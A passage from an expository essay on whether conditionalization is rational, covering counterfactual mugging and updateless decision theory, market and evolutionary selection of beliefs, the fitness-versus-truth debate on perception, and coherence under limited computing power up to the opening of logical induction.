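### Paying for a toss that went the other way

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a completely honest and reliable predictor called Omega, who has just tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. You hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

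Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, an agent who conditionalizes has credence 1 in tails, so she expects to lose $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses. If she then maximizes expected utility, she refuses.

If she could have chosen a successor before the toss, she would have chosen one that pays. So updating first and then acting on the new credences is not reflectively stable in this case. If Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, it only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time for paying to be the better policy.

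This doesn't contradict Brown's result that, judged by the agent's earlier credences, no updating plan does better than conditionalization, because Brown assumed that what an agent gets in one state doesn't depend on what she would have done in another. In Omega's game, what she would do after tails determines what she gets after heads. The 2026 theorem has a similar restriction, because it fixes in advance which lottery each action leads to in each scenario. A comment on the LessWrong post *How not to be stupid starting up* describes updating as roughly, but not precisely, reflectively consistent.

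What such an agent would turn itself into depends on how it evaluates its choices and when it makes them. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what is likely to happen given that the agent takes it. Suppose Omega makes its predictions by scanning the agent. According to LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist would commit to paying if asked before the scan, because her commitment would affect what the scan finds. After the scan she would refuse, even if she didn't yet know how the coin had landed. An evidential decision theorist, on the usual assumptions, would still commit after the scan, as long as she hadn't learned how the coin had landed.

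A causal agent that redesigned itself on Monday would therefore build a successor that pays predictors who scan it from then on, but refuses to pay a predictor who uses a scan from the week before. This successor differs from both the original agent and an agent that always pays. An agent whose way of reasoning is unstable has a reason to change it, but different agents can end up with different ways of reasoning.

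### Choosing a policy by the prior

In August 2009, Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, which always pays. An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, then does whatever that policy prescribes for its situation, rather than choosing the action that is best given what it has seen. It acts as though it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

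An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In the original umbrella example, the best policy by the woman's prior is to take the umbrella if the sky is dark, so the agent does that, as a conditionalizer would. The two behave differently only when an agent's choice after one observation affects what it gets after another.

Dai's first version of UDT chose each action separately, which created a coordination problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows an agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that expects its simulated counterpart to take $10 has reason to take $10 too. Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies and so selects the best one, which is to take $20 in both cases.

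Three months after proposing the theory, Dai raised the underlying issue in a post titled *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* The usual case for updating assumes that an agent sticks to her earlier plans and also ignores branches that the evidence has ruled out. If the coin lands tails, she can't do both. A conditionalizer gives up her plan, while an updateless agent keeps hers and still gives weight to the heads branch, even though she knows it didn't happen.

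### Is this still Bayesian reasoning?

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* concludes that expected utility maximisation is a mistake. The commenter argues that reflectively stable agents are updateless, whereas all the arguments for utility they know of assume that agents stop caring about possible worlds in which they observed something different. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* notes that derivations of expected utility make the related assumption that what you prefer to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in others.

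Omega's game alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The reason to pay is that the policy of paying has an expected utility of $4,950, calculated from a coherent prior. Anyone who rejects coherent credences or expected utility needs another reason to pay. The case undermines only the habit of updating first and then choosing by the new credences alone.

Paying Omega doesn't even show that the payer has the wrong credence in tails. Suppose that after seeing tails she can pay 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails, and that Omega's behavior doesn't depend on this bet. Buying the ticket after tails is the best policy by her prior, so she buys it. Judged by her bets, she is as sure of tails as any conditionalizer. She pays Omega because the payment is linked to what happens if the coin lands heads, not because she doubts that it landed tails.

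So if Bayesian reasoning means having a coherent prior and choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, the mugging gives an agent no reason to abandon it. But a Bayesian agent in the stricter sense also acts on its updated credences, and such an agent would redesign itself if it expected to meet predictors like Omega.

A defender of the stricter sense can also question whether the agent has learned that the coin landed tails. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating her, then when Omega asks her for $100 she may be the simulation. Suppose Omega runs one simulation if the coin lands heads and none otherwise, and she gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real person after tails. If she cares about the real person's winnings, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is again $4,950. She can then conditionalize and still pay. This argument wouldn't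 work if Omega could predict her without simulating anyone who shares her experience.

### Do such predictors matter?

Omega is hypothetical, and a different predictor could reward the opposite policy. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega, then paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, so an updateless agent would refuse if the two predictors were equally likely.

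To dismiss No-mega, an updateless agent has to say that its prior made Omega more likely. It isn't supposed to update on Omega's appearance, so it can't call No-mega irrelevant just because Omega has appeared.

Another commenter imagined a predictor who kills your family unless you follow "alphabetic" decision theory. Any agent that cared about its family and expected to meet this predictor would want to adopt that theory, however badly it worked elsewhere. So no way of reasoning is stable in every conceivable environment. Whether conditionalizing agents would change themselves depends on how often others treat them according to what they would have done in situations that never arose.

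Weaker versions of the problem come up in ordinary life. In an example from the same discussion, a company has two $100 lottery tickets left, and one of them must win the $10,000 prize. You aren't there, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably feel that they owe him $100. But you will see Bob again, and he may do you another favour, so an agent that updates in the usual way also has good reasons to repay him.

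Threats are a better example. Alice warns that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Say she would lose 10 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge. Bob has a 1% chance of stealing if he believes her and a 20% chance otherwise. Her expected loss is then 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 if she is vengeful and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she is forgiving. Once Bob has stolen, though, revenge only makes things worse for her, so standard game theory treats it as irrational. An updateless agent would still carry it out. Bob needs only a fair judgement of Alice's character, not superhuman foresight. The problem is likely to be more common for a program whose code others can read or run in advance.

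### Objections to updatelessness

The obvious objection to paying is that the payer hands over $100 and gets nothing. Defenders of paying reply that she would have wanted to be someone who pays. This is a good reason to make herself one beforehand, but someone who denies that earlier plans bind a later self won't accept it as a reason to pay after tails. The same disagreement arose over whether an agent must carry out an updating plan once the evidence has arrived.

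The objection is stronger if the payments recur. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads, and asks for payment every week based on the same digit. An agent whose prior gave even and odd equal credence will adopt a policy of paying. If it then calculates that the digit is odd, it will keep paying $5,200 a year for the sake of a possibility that arithmetic rules out, whereas a conditionalizer would stop after doing the calculation.

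The agent could avoid this by using the credences it had after calculating the digit, but then it needs a principled way to choose which earlier credences to use. *Open-minded updatelessness* uses "time 0" to mean the moment whose knowledge the agent relies on. An earlier time 0 lets the agent keep more of the commitments it would have wanted to make, including deals that would have looked good beforehand, but makes it rely on a prior formed when it knew less. Coherence permits many priors, so an updateless agent can also be stuck with a poor one in cases where evidence would have led a conditionalizer to change course.

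Updateless reasoning also faces technical difficulties. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will receive $1,000. If it does, it can celebrate with an embarrassing dance, which reduces the value of the money to $900. It has a credence of 0.4 that it will get the money and dance, and 0.1 that it will get the money and not dance. An updateless agent has to compare the policies of dancing and not dancing, so it needs the chance of receiving the money under each. Those chances would differ if, for example, a donor gave money only to agents that would dance. The agent's credences imply an 80% chance that it will dance if it gets the money, but they don't include the chance of getting the money under either policy. Adding the missing chances to the problem would assume what the theory is supposed to work out.

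The agent also has to estimate how its own program will behave in situations it has never been in. But logic determines what a program does with a given input, and the usual axioms of probability require certainty about logical truths. UDT therefore needs a theory of logical uncertainty, which *Updateless Decision Theory* describes as not yet properly formalised.

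## Selection of beliefs by markets and by evolution

An agent that redesigns itself has to see a reason to change, but competition can change which beliefs prevail without anyone seeing one, because people who act on better beliefs tend to gain money or offspring at the expense of others. In one simple kind of betting market, the market as a whole updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, even though none of the bettors updates.

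### Two stubborn bettors

Ann and Ben start with $50 each and bet on repeated tosses of a coin. Ann's credence in heads is always 0.7 and Ben's is always 0.5. Before each toss, they each divide all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their credences. After the toss, they split the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on the side that came up.

| | Stake on heads | Stake on tails | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails |
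|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $35 | $15 | $58.33 | $37.50 |
| Ben | $25 | $25 | $41.67 | $62.50 |

Bettors have put $60 of the $100 pool on heads, so a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads effectively costs $0.60.

An onlooker might be certain that either Ann or Ben has the chance of heads right, and give each a credence of 0.5. Her credence in heads would then be 0.6, the same as the price. After the coin lands heads, her credence that Ann is right becomes 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.6, or about 0.583, which is Ann's share of the money. After tails it would be 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.375, again matching Ann's share. The price for the second toss will also match her new credence in heads, and the match continues for as long as Ann and Ben play.

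*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves this for any number of traders who follow the Kelly rule of betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the price m is below her credence p, a Kelly bettor spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on heads tickets and keeps the rest. Ann would spend a quarter of her $50 and end up with the same amounts as in the table. In general, heads multiplies a trader's wealth by p/m and tails multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). Bayes' theorem would multiply the credence that the trader is right by the same factors.

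If the coin lands heads 70 times in the first 100 tosses, Ben will have about three cents left. Ann wins because her credence was right from the start, and she has learned nothing. The market as a whole behaves like a Bayesian, but this gives no reason to expect the people in it to become Bayesian.

### The same equation in biology

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the mix of types in a population changes. If a fraction x of the population belongs to some type, its fraction in the next generation is

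x_new = x × f / f̄

where f is the type's fitness, meaning how many offspring its members leave on average, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose half the plants in a field are of a type that leaves 7 offspring each and the other half are of a type that leaves 5. The first type's share will rise to 0.5 × 7 / 6, or 58.3%, just as Ann's did after heads.

*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) compares this equation with Bayes' theorem. A type's share of the population corresponds to a prior credence, its fitness to the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, and average fitness to the overall probability of the evidence. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), Harper and Shalizi independently noticed the correspondence in 2009.

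Shalizi stressed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but that a process following the equation need not be Bayesian updating. Many things grow in proportion to their size and have shares that add up to 1 without any inference taking place. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) explains that the equation is also more general than Bayesian updating, because a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. In Bayesian updating, the likelihood of the evidence under a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the hypotheses currently are.

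Mutation also breaks the simple correspondence. If 1% of each type's offspring turn into the other type, the first type's share will be about 58.2% instead of 58.3%. No single application of Bayes' theorem describes that extra step, but it resembles what a Bayesian would do if she thought someone might swap the coin between tosses. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes selection and mutation as alternating steps, like those in methods for tracking a hidden quantity that keeps changing.

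### When accurate traders survive

Economists have long argued that markets reward accurate beliefs, but a trader with accurate beliefs can still go broke if she doesn't bet like Ann and Ben. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7. Cara knows this and bets to maximize her expected wealth. When heads tickets cost $0.60, she spends all her money on them and loses it all the first time the coin lands tails. Ben has the wrong credence but never stakes everything on one side, so he outlasts her.

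This fits a 1992 result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, which Sandroni summarises in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). If traders all save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of what they will have next period eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody does this, the traders with the most accurate predictions won't necessarily become the richest.

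In Sandroni's model, traders choose how much to save. Among traders who discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. A market is complete if people can trade tickets on every possible course of events. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in complete markets, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

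To see why attitudes to risk drop out, consider a trader's best plan. For any course of events h up to year t, she buys tickets on h until

β^t × P(h) × (value to her of one more dollar after h) = λ × (price of a ticket on h)

Here β is her discount factor (the weight she gives next year relative to this year), P(h) is her credence in h, and λ is a constant that depends on her wealth. All traders face the same price. So if Ann and Ben are equally patient, and Ben's credence in what actually happens keeps shrinking relative to Ann's, the value of an extra dollar to Ben must keep rising relative to its value to Ann. That happens as his spending falls towards zero. This reasoning assumes that a dollar becomes enormously valuable to anyone close to ruin, so it doesn't apply to Cara.

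Patience can make up for inaccuracy. Suppose there is one toss a year and the chance of heads is 0.6. Ben's credence of 0.5 shrinks his wealth by about 2% a year relative to that of a trader who knows the chance. But if his discount factor is 0.98 and hers is 0.95, he saves more, which raises his relative wealth by about 3% a year. He will eventually have nearly all the wealth.

Other things being equal, Blume and Easley find that markets favour traders who update by Bayes' rule and whose priors don't exclude the truth. Among such traders, the number of possibilities they consider matters too. Suppose again that the chance of heads is 0.6, and that all the traders follow the Kelly rule:

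- One trader thinks that the chance is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and gives each a prior of 1/3. She will always have at least a third as much money as if she had known the truth from the start.
- Another spreads her prior evenly over every chance from 0 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, she has about 1/26 as much as if she had known the truth, and this fraction keeps shrinking.

The second trader's credence approaches 0.6, but she loses too much money while learning. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley show that the survival conditions in these papers are necessary but not sufficient.

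When markets are incomplete, these conclusions can fail, and traders' preferences about risk can again affect who survives. For instance, a trader who wrongly expects a recession may save more than one who judges the risk correctly. If nobody sells tickets that pay out in a recession, the more accurate trader can't profit from the other's mistake, and the pessimist may end up richer.

### When every trader is wrong

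Suppose that the chance of heads is 0.6 and only Ann and Ben are betting. Ann's credence in heads is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.5. With $50 each, they set a price of $0.60, which is exactly right. But Ben's credence is slightly better by the logarithmic score, which determines how their wealth grows here. Over tens of thousands of tosses he will take almost all of Ann's money, and the price will move to $0.50 because she will have too little left for her error to offset his. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this as a general problem with models of market selection.

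Conditionalizing can also be a mistake when the truth isn't among the possibilities one considers. Dora thinks the chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.7. She begins with equal credence in each and updates by Bayes' rule. Ed considers the same two possibilities, but he averages them once and keeps a credence of 0.6 in heads whatever happens. They start with equal wealth and both bet by the Kelly rule. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Dora has only 11% of their combined wealth. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, she has about a billionth of it. Dora loses because updating moves her towards whichever hypothesis fits slightly better, although the average of the two fits better than either.

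A Bayesian can reply that the fault lay in Dora's prior, not her updating. If she had given even a small credence to 0.6, she would have kept at least that fraction of what Ed made. But she had no way of knowing which possibility to add. Real markets are much more complicated than coins, so it would be surprising if any trader's prior included the exact truth. Blume and Easley's result in favour of Bayesians doesn't cover traders whose priors leave it out.

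*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley by letting some traders' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus, though not in a fully rational way. To see how this can help, suppose Ann and Ben each now adopt a credence halfway between their own opinion and the current price. When Ben has nearly all the money, the price is close to $0.50, so Ann's credence is about 0.6 and she gains on him. When Ann has nearly all the money, the price is close to $0.70, so Ben's credence is about 0.6 and he gains on her. Neither drives the other out, and the price keeps returning towards $0.60. Neither is conditionalizing, since they give the price the same weight however well it has predicted past tosses.

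### Does natural selection favour conditionalization?

In evolution, success means leaving more offspring. Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, asks whether animals that update by Bayes' rule would do so. In his example, an animal is looking for food where there may be a snake or a leopard. The table shows how many offspring it has for each action and how often each situation occurs.

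| Action | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without further information, staying put is best, with an average of 5 offspring. Now suppose the animal gets a reliable warning whenever there is a predator, but the warning doesn't reveal which kind. Okasha compares three policies. All of them stay put when there is no warning:

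- An animal that ignores the warning still averages 5 offspring.
- An animal that makes its worst possible result as good as it can will flee, and averages 5.67.
- An animal that acts like a Bayesian will climb, because two-thirds of warnings are about snakes, and averages 6.33.

Okasha proves that a policy has the highest possible average if and only if, after every signal, it picks an action with the highest average given that signal. The proof adds up the gains over all the signals, as Good's proof did for free evidence.

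The result improves on Brown's argument for conditionalization in two ways. Okasha uses the actual frequencies of snakes and leopards instead of the agent's own credences, so the best policy is actually useful. He also compares every possible policy without assuming anything about how an animal carries it out, whereas Brown assumed that the agent would choose by her updated credences.

For the same reason, the proof doesn't show that animals have credences. An animal born with the rule "climb when warned" follows the best policy without representing how common snakes are. Okasha accepts that such an animal is Bayesian only in an "as if" sense, and he doesn't try to say when evolution would produce real beliefs instead. One possible route, he suggests, is for natural selection to give animals roughly correct priors and a desire for whatever helps them reproduce. If they then choose by expected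 utility, conditionalizing will give them the best policy, though he notes that people are notoriously bad at it.

### Risks that a whole population shares

Okasha's argument assumes that the policy with the highest average number of offspring will spread. This holds in a large population if each animal's luck is independent of the others', as it may be with snakes. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, shows that when something like a hard winter affects every animal at once, natural selection favours something other than the highest average.

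Imagine four types of plant that live for one year, in a place where wet and dry years are equally common:

| Type | Offspring per plant | Average | Descendants of each plant after 10 wet and 10 dry years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.2 every year | 2.2 | 7 million |
| Shared risk | 4 in wet years, 1 in dry years | 2.5 | 1 million |
| Separate risk | 4 or 1, with an even chance for each plant | 2.5 | 91 million |
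| Mixed | 30% of plants grow like the shared-risk type and the rest like the cautious type | 2.29 | 11 million |

The shared-risk type has higher average yearly growth than the cautious type, but does worse in the long run because growth multiplies from year to year. Over one wet year and one dry year, its numbers multiply by 4 × 1 = 4, and the cautious type's multiply by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84. The separate-risk type avoids this problem because about half its plants do well every year.

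Robson finds that natural selection favours types that avoid shared risks more than independent ones, and that their choices needn't fit expected utility theory. For example, the mixed type outgrows both the cautious and the shared-risk types, but someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a random choice between two options to the better of the two.

Selection can even favour gambles that look worse for each individual. If the separate-risk plants left 3.9 or 1 offspring instead of 4 or 1, each would face a worse gamble than a shared-risk plant does, but their numbers would still grow by a factor of 2.45 a year, compared with about 2 for the shared-risk plants.

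This also affects which beliefs selection favours. Suppose an animal faces the same choice between 2.2 offspring for certain and a shared gamble that gives 4 in a wet year and 1 otherwise. If it always maximises its expected number of offspring, it gambles when its credence in a wet year is above 0.4. An animal with the correct credence of 0.5 therefore gambles, and its descendants multiply more slowly than those of an animal whose credence is wrongly stuck at 0.3, which takes the certain option. Okasha concludes that where risks are shared, animals that update in some non-Bayesian way could have the advantage.

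However, choices alone don't separate probabilities from utilities, so we can describe the successful animal differently. An animal that underestimates the chance of a wet year may choose just like one that has the right credence but values offspring less in wet years. Heller and Nehama report that a population grows fastest if its members maximise a logarithmic utility for shared risks and a linear one for independent risks. Okasha credits Alan Grafen and Philip Curry with another proposal, that an animal should maximise its expected share of the whole population's offspring. With suitable utilities, then, accurate credences and conditionalization could again be best. Okasha thinks this solution works in principle but is unrealistic, because real animals can't tell how well the rest of the population will do. He concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating to evolve, but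 that the argument isn't conclusive.

In later models, whether the argument for Bayesian updating holds depends on details of an animal's life history as well as on shared risks such as the weather. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* separates shared risks that alter birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly kill part of the population, and finds that expected utility still describes the best response to the first kind. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, give conditions under which shared risks to the fertility of young animals make a population grow faster.

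### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution works against accurate perception. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where icons help people use the machine by hiding how it works. Under this "interface theory", perceptions of objects and even of space may not resemble reality at all. *Interfacing consciousness*, a later statement of the theory, puts the probability that an apple someone sees is really there at "almost certainly zero".

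In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues support the theory with a theorem about two strategies. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable state has the highest fitness. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the states that could have caused each sensation, weighted by probability.

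In their example, an animal chooses between two foods by smell:

| Food | How common it is | Fitness from eating it | Chance of smell 1 | Chance of smell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Smell 1 most probably comes from food B and smell 2 from food C. Since B is better than C, the Truth animal picks smell 1 and gets an average fitness of 5. But one time in five, smell 2 comes from the excellent food A. This raises the average for smell 2 to 6.6, so the Fitness-only animal picks it and does better.

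The theorem covers all possible fitness functions and priors. If an animal has n possible sensations, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is at least 80% for 11 sensations and 98% for 101. This bound assumes that every pairing of the sensations the two strategies rank highest is equally likely, so it may not hold in environments where the most probable state is a good guide to average fitness.

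A more serious problem is that both animals use Bayes' rule, but the Truth animal then discards every state except the most probable one. The woman who treated an 80% reliable forecast as certain made a similar mistake. Okasha calls the Fitness-only policy Bayesian, and an animal needs accurate probabilities for all the states to follow it. So the theorem shows that weighing every possibility is better than acting on a best guess, not that inaccurate credences are better than accurate ones.

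Prakash and colleagues would deny that their winning strategy is evidence for accurate perception. They say they described both strategies as making inferences about the world only so they could compete on equal terms. In their view, perceptual inference takes place among an animal's own representations, whose structure needn't match the world's.

Some errors may be useful for simpler reasons. A discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that survives more often because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. But the animal could get the same benefit by seeing the distance correctly and running away sooner. Seeing distances accurately is also safer if the animal has to judge whether it can jump across a stream.

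### One goal or many

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, develop this point about other uses. In one of their examples, a frog lays its eggs in moderately salty water but finds the best food in fresh water. Suppose there are 11 levels of salt, and the frog can see only two colours. The value of each level for its eggs, from the freshest water to the saltiest, is 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0. For food, let the values fall steadily from 20 to 0. When the frog chooses between a pool of each colour, its average results are:

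| How the frog sees the water | Laying eggs | Feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Five middle levels green, the rest red | 17.6 | 10 |
| Five freshest levels red, the rest green | 11 | 16 |

The first way of seeing is ideal for laying eggs but useless for finding food, because it gives very fresh and very salty water the same colour. The second preserves the order of the salt levels, so Berke and colleagues count it as accurate, or "veridical". A frog that feeds twice as often as it lays eggs will do better with the second.

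Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that saw 11 resources in two colours, assigned at random. The agents made 100 choices per generation and left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations in how they saw each resource. About 99% of the possible ways of seeing were not veridical. The researchers varied the number of tasks, each with its own payoffs, and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number. The agents always knew which task they were doing but couldn't change how they saw the resources between tasks.

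With one task, a veridical way of seeing became the most common in 8% of simulations, which roughly agrees with earlier results from Hoffman's group. The figure was 12% with five tasks, had passed 50% by 200 tasks, and reached 97% with 2,000.

The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. In further simulations with only two tasks, veridical perception won in about 10% of cases when the two sets of payoffs were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth. So an animal with only a few goals can benefit from accurate perception if those goals are very different.

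The argument depends on perception staying the same when an animal's goals change. If an apple could look one way to someone who wanted to eat it and another way to someone who wanted to throw it, perception could be distorted differently for each goal. Berke and colleagues think human perception doesn't work like this, but acknowledge that the question is controversial. They also note that an animal able to perceive more dimensions than it has tasks could devote some dimensions to particular tasks. They suggest that the interface theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as a dung beetle.

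The simulations also don't test the interface theory's most radical claim, that reality has nothing like the order people perceive. They assume that the world contains resources in a definite order and examine only whether two colours come to reflect that order.

Still, they fit Levinstein's argument and the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which also suggest that accuracy is more useful to an agent with varied goals than to one with a single fixed goal. Competition creates pressure towards accuracy only if it tests agents on a similar variety of tasks. A market tests traders only on the events people bet on, so a trader can be wrong about everything else and still make money.

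## Coherence with limited computing power, in theory and in AI models

Agents in competition can lose by thinking too slowly as well as by having wrong beliefs. A trader who spends a week on a forecast may find that the price has moved, and an animal that stops to weigh every possibility may get eaten. Yet most arguments for coherent credences assume that an agent can work out all the consequences of her beliefs without using any time or memory. If her time and memory are limited, keeping her credences coherent leaves less of both for other tasks.

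### What exact coherence demands

Thirty yes-or-no propositions, such as whether it will rain on each of the next 30 days, have about a billion combinations of true and false. Coherent credences have to fit a single probability distribution over all of them. A probabilistic network can describe that distribution with fewer numbers by recording only the direct influences between propositions. If each proposition depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough.

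Calculating probabilities from the network can still be very slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard in general. Nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems that stays fast in the worst cases as the problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For example, a network can start with coin tosses and end with a proposition that is true exactly when the tosses satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The proposition's probability is above zero exactly when some combination of outcomes satisfies them all. Anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could also quickly tell whether any such list can be satisfied, which is itself an NP-hard problem. Inference is much easier in many networks, but a reasoner can't count on meeting only those.

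Coherence is even more demanding for logical claims. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A coherent agent must be at least as confident of a proposition as of anything that implies it, so she must be as sure of this digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, we can't expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

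### When thinking has a price

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, also distinguished in 1971 between perfect, or "type I", rationality and "type II" rationality, which takes into account the resources that thinking uses. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Russell and Subramanian, describes this distinction.

An example from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, shows how the cost can change which credence is best. An agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of a very distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Assume that she faces many such choices, that half the digits are 1, and that she can't predict them without calculating them. Her average results are:

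| Procedure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Calculate the digit, then choose | 0.8 minus the cost of calculating |
| Give each value a credence of 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Guess the digit and become certain of the guess | 0.55 |

Calculating is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.2. Otherwise her best procedure is to have a credence of 0.5 in the claim. This violates the strict axioms, because the claim is either mathematically true or mathematically false. Guessing would give her the coherent credence half the time, but she would earn less.

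This is a bigger problem for the argument from usefulness than Bales's point that some faults aren't worth repairing. The agent's incoherence here is part of the best procedure she can run with her limited computing power, not a fault left over from a worse design.

A defender can relax the axioms to allow uncertainty about unfinished calculations, and treat their results like coin tosses. *ARCHES* notes that many theories of bounded rationality do this. It works for one digit, but if the agent is uncertain about thousands of related calculations, her credences in their results must also be coherent with one another, and checking that they are takes more calculation.

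Russell and Subramanian prefer to ask which program would do best on a given machine. They suspect, but have not proved, that simple designs that would be rational with unlimited time may be poor starting points for finding that program. If so, a machine that improved itself within its computing limits might not resemble an approximate Bayesian at any stage.

### Rules of thumb that predict better

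Simple rules can save effort and also be more accurate than fuller models. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, for instance, a person using the rule checks clues in order of reliability, bases the decision on the first one that tells the cities apart, and ignores the rest. In their tests, take-the-best often predicted new cases better than a statistical model that weighed all the clues, although the model fitted the old cases better.

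The reason is that a model with many adjustable parts also fits the accidents in its data. Suppose it rains on 15% of mornings in six months of the year and on 25% in the other six. The woman with the umbrella can estimate a separate rate for each month from her records, or use one rate for the whole year. The table gives the expected squared error of her estimate for a month:

| Mornings recorded in each month | Separate monthly rates | One rate for the year |
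|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0158 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0026 |

With ten mornings a month, the cruder method has about a quarter of the error, even though it assumes something false.

Bayesians reply that such rules succeed because they approximate Bayesian inference with a suitable prior. Someone would use one rate for the year if her prior made her certain that all months were alike. Under a better prior, monthly rates would usually lie within a few points of the yearly average. With ten mornings a month, she would then give about 14% of the weight to a month's own record and the rest to the yearly rate, and her expected error would fall to about 0.0034.

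This explains when the rule works and shows how to improve it. But the complete class theorem implies that almost any sensible policy is best under some prior, so finding such a prior afterwards is not strong evidence that anyone reasoned from it. The woman may also reasonably decide that going from 0.0038 to 0.0034 isn't worth the arithmetic.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

If exact coherence is out of reach, we need a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. Garrabrant and colleagues propose one called logical induction. They treat the reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens every day. If her credence in a mathematical sentence is 0.5, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents that is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems.

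The traders are programs that can run for longer each day, but their running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n (a polynomial limit). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a limit while its possible gains don't. Garrabrant and colleagues count a gain or loss as possible if the theorems proved so far don't rule it out by simple logic. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

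For example, if the reasoner always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the proof appeared, each further purchase would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, and the total would grow without limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If a proof then shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

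The standard for logical inductors is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, where any guaranteed loss is a sign of irrationality. A logical inductor can suffer guaranteed losses as long as no efficient trader can keep increasing them without limit while risking only a bounded amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a program that meets this standard and prove that anything meeting it has many other good properties:

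- *Its credences settle down.* If a price kept moving below 0.4 and back above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
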